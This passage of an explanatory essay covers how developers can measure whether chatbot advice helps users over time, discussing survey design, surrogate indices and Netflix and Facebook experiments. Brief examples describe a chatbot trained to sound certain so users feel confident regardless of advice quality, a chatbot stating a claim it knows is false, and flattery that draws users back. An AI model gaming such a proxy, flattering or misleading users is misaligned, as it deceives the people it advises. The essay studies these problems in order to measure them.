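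Platforms can reduce the problem in several ways. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, note that platforms usually show surveys to a random sample of users, whereas a few very active users account for most clicks and likes. Random selection doesn't control which of the sampled users answer, however. Xu (2024) points to both difficulties in questionnaires about recommendations. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that the team behind a news recommender considered paying readers to complete its surveys. Hinge also surveys people who no longer use the app, as it explains in *You might get a survey from us*. Some of them may have given up on dating and others may have found a partner, so the company could learn little from their silence alone.

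### Predicting later results from early signals

Even with a perfect survey, a developer might wait a year to learn whether a change to its chatbot had helped. Economists who study education or job training face longer waits. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, a paper that first appeared in 2019, describe a way to estimate long-term effects sooner. For a chatbot, it would work like this:

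1. In the records of past users, find how well early signals predict the rating people give after a year. The early signals might be a rating after one week and whether the user has taken a first step. The predicted one-year rating is the surrogate index.
2. Give new users either the old or the new version of the chatbot at random, and record the same early signals.
3. Calculate the index for each new user, and subtract the average for the old version from the average for the new one.

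If Y is the rating after a year, S the early signals and X what the developer knew about the user beforehand, the index is the average of Y among past users with the same S and X:

Index = E[Y | S, X]

Suppose the index estimated from the records is 1 + 0.5 × (rating after one week) + 1 × (first step), where "first step" is 1 for users who took the step and 0 for the rest. If the new version raises the average one-week rating by 0.2 points and the share of users who take the first step by 10 percentage points, its estimated effect after a year is (0.5 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.1) = 0.2 points.

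The method needs two main assumptions besides random assignment. The first, surrogacy, is that the new version affects the later result only through the early signals. This assumption would fail if the new version gave people false information that did no harm until months later. The second, comparability, is that early signals predict later results in the same way for new users as for past ones. Nobody can check either assumption with the early data alone.

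Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. An experiment with 5,445 people in Riverside had found that the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover this figure from its early ones. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment.

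| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment in those quarters | Nine-year effect estimated by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect. Assuming that the early gain would last would have given a prediction nearly twice as large. But the index was far too low after one quarter, and the researchers could tell that six were enough only because they knew the true effect. Comparability also failed their test, because employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than elsewhere after allowing for early results and background. Athey and colleagues calculated that, without assuming comparability, the six-quarter data would have been compatible with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points.

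Employment in the first year and a half is also an early part of the result they wanted to predict, whereas a thumbs-up is not an early part of a successful career move. The user's own forecast of their later rating might be a closer signal. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people guessed how they would rate films. When they rated the film at least 30 days later, their guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.55 for a standard method that learns from past ratings. After at least 90 days, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. But the guesses were no better than the standard method at predicting which of two films the same person would prefer after 30 days, and were worse after 90, though that last comparison included only 27 people. People also know far more about how films make them feel than about how a divorce would.

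Online companies have tested early signals on a large scale. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Of the changes the surrogate index favoured, 79 per cent also passed a test on two months of data, but the index missed 35 per cent of the changes that passed. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts largely agreed that a change with a good short-term effect rarely has a bad long-term one.

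The exceptions they listed included changes to the quality of content, the changes most like better or worse advice. In one experiment, Facebook removed some of its protections against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. These users were more active by most metrics after a month, but less active after two years.

### When training breaks the link

A signal that predicts good results may stop predicting them once a developer trains a chatbot to produce it. Suppose half of a chatbot's advice is good, and users leave the conversation confident after 80 per cent of the good advice and 20 per cent of the poor advice. In records from before the training, 80 per cent of confident users therefore had good advice, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

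The developer now rewards the chatbot for making users confident. It learns to sound certain, and 90 per cent of users leave confident whether its advice is good or poor. An index based on the old records estimates that (0.9 × 80) + (0.1 × 20) = 74 per cent of the advice is good, although the true figure is still 50 per cent.

Athey and colleagues give a similar warning about advertising. People who click on an informative advertisement may be likely to buy the product, but a misleading one can attract clicks without making anyone want the product. They suggest adding signals, such as the time people spend on the seller's website. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, a company finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, it can raise activity at 7 days without affecting activity at 60.

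The link may also have been misleading from the start. Cheerful users may give high ratings both at the end of a conversation and a year later, so the first rating predicts the second even if raising the first would not change the second. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that hidden causes of this kind lead to overestimates of long-term effects, and the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

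A developer can limit these problems by giving each new version to a random group, waiting for that group's real later ratings and recalculating the index from them. Sigerson and colleagues think that even a few long experiments are very valuable and irreplaceable. Someone also has to decide what the later survey should ask.

### Three questions about the same advice

Small changes in wording can change people's answers. According to Engadget (2018), Hinge said that in early tests 90 per cent of members called their first dates great and 72 per cent wanted a second. If both figures cover the same people, at least 18 per cent called the date great but did not want a second. Experts from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people nearly always choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has therefore used a scale on which four of the five answers were favourable, from "good"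 to "absolutely outstanding".

A developer could ask users whether a chatbot's advice was good, whether it worked out, or whether they would take the same advice again knowing only what they knew then. Suppose a chatbot advises three people. It tells Helen that a job is probably worth taking but that a new manager is always a risk, and the manager turns out to be unfair. It tells Tom to put all his savings into one company, and the shares double. It tells Ruth that a pair of headphones will block her neighbour's drums, although it has information showing they won't.

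| | Was the answer good? | Did it work out? | Would you take it again, knowing only what you knew then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen: sound advice, bad luck | Could be either | No | Yes |
| Tom: reckless advice, good luck | Probably yes | Yes | No, if he can ignore the result |
| Ruth: a false claim she believed | No | No | Yes |

"Was the answer good?" is the least useful question, because Helen may think it asks how clear the answer was, how sensible it was or what happened next. "Did it work out?" is easier to answer, but one person's reply depends on luck as well as the advice.

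Only the third question could give the right verdict on both Helen and Tom. It is hard for them to answer, though, because outcome bias affects even people who think that results should not count. The chatbot could help by showing them the original conversation before they answer, which would at least remind them of what they knew. The question fails for Ruth because, knowing only what she knew then, she would believe the false claim again and buy the same headphones. Anyone who uses this question in a survey should therefore also ask whether anything the chatbot said turned out to be untrue.

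Asking people whether they would come back has the same problems. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta developed a survey question about whether users intend to return to a platform for similar content. The question may suit a company that wants to keep its users, but using it to rate advice could reward flattery, since people in Cheng's experiments were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

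For common problems such as back pain, "Did it work out?" is probably the best question to train on, because a developer can average thousands of people's answers and compare them with those of a similar group who received different advice. The question should be about the back pain rather than life in general, since Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to what platforms show people usually move measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A rare decision like Helen's may have too few similar cases to average out the luck. In that case, her answer to the third question, together with a check of what the chatbot told her, would be more informative than whether she likes her manager.
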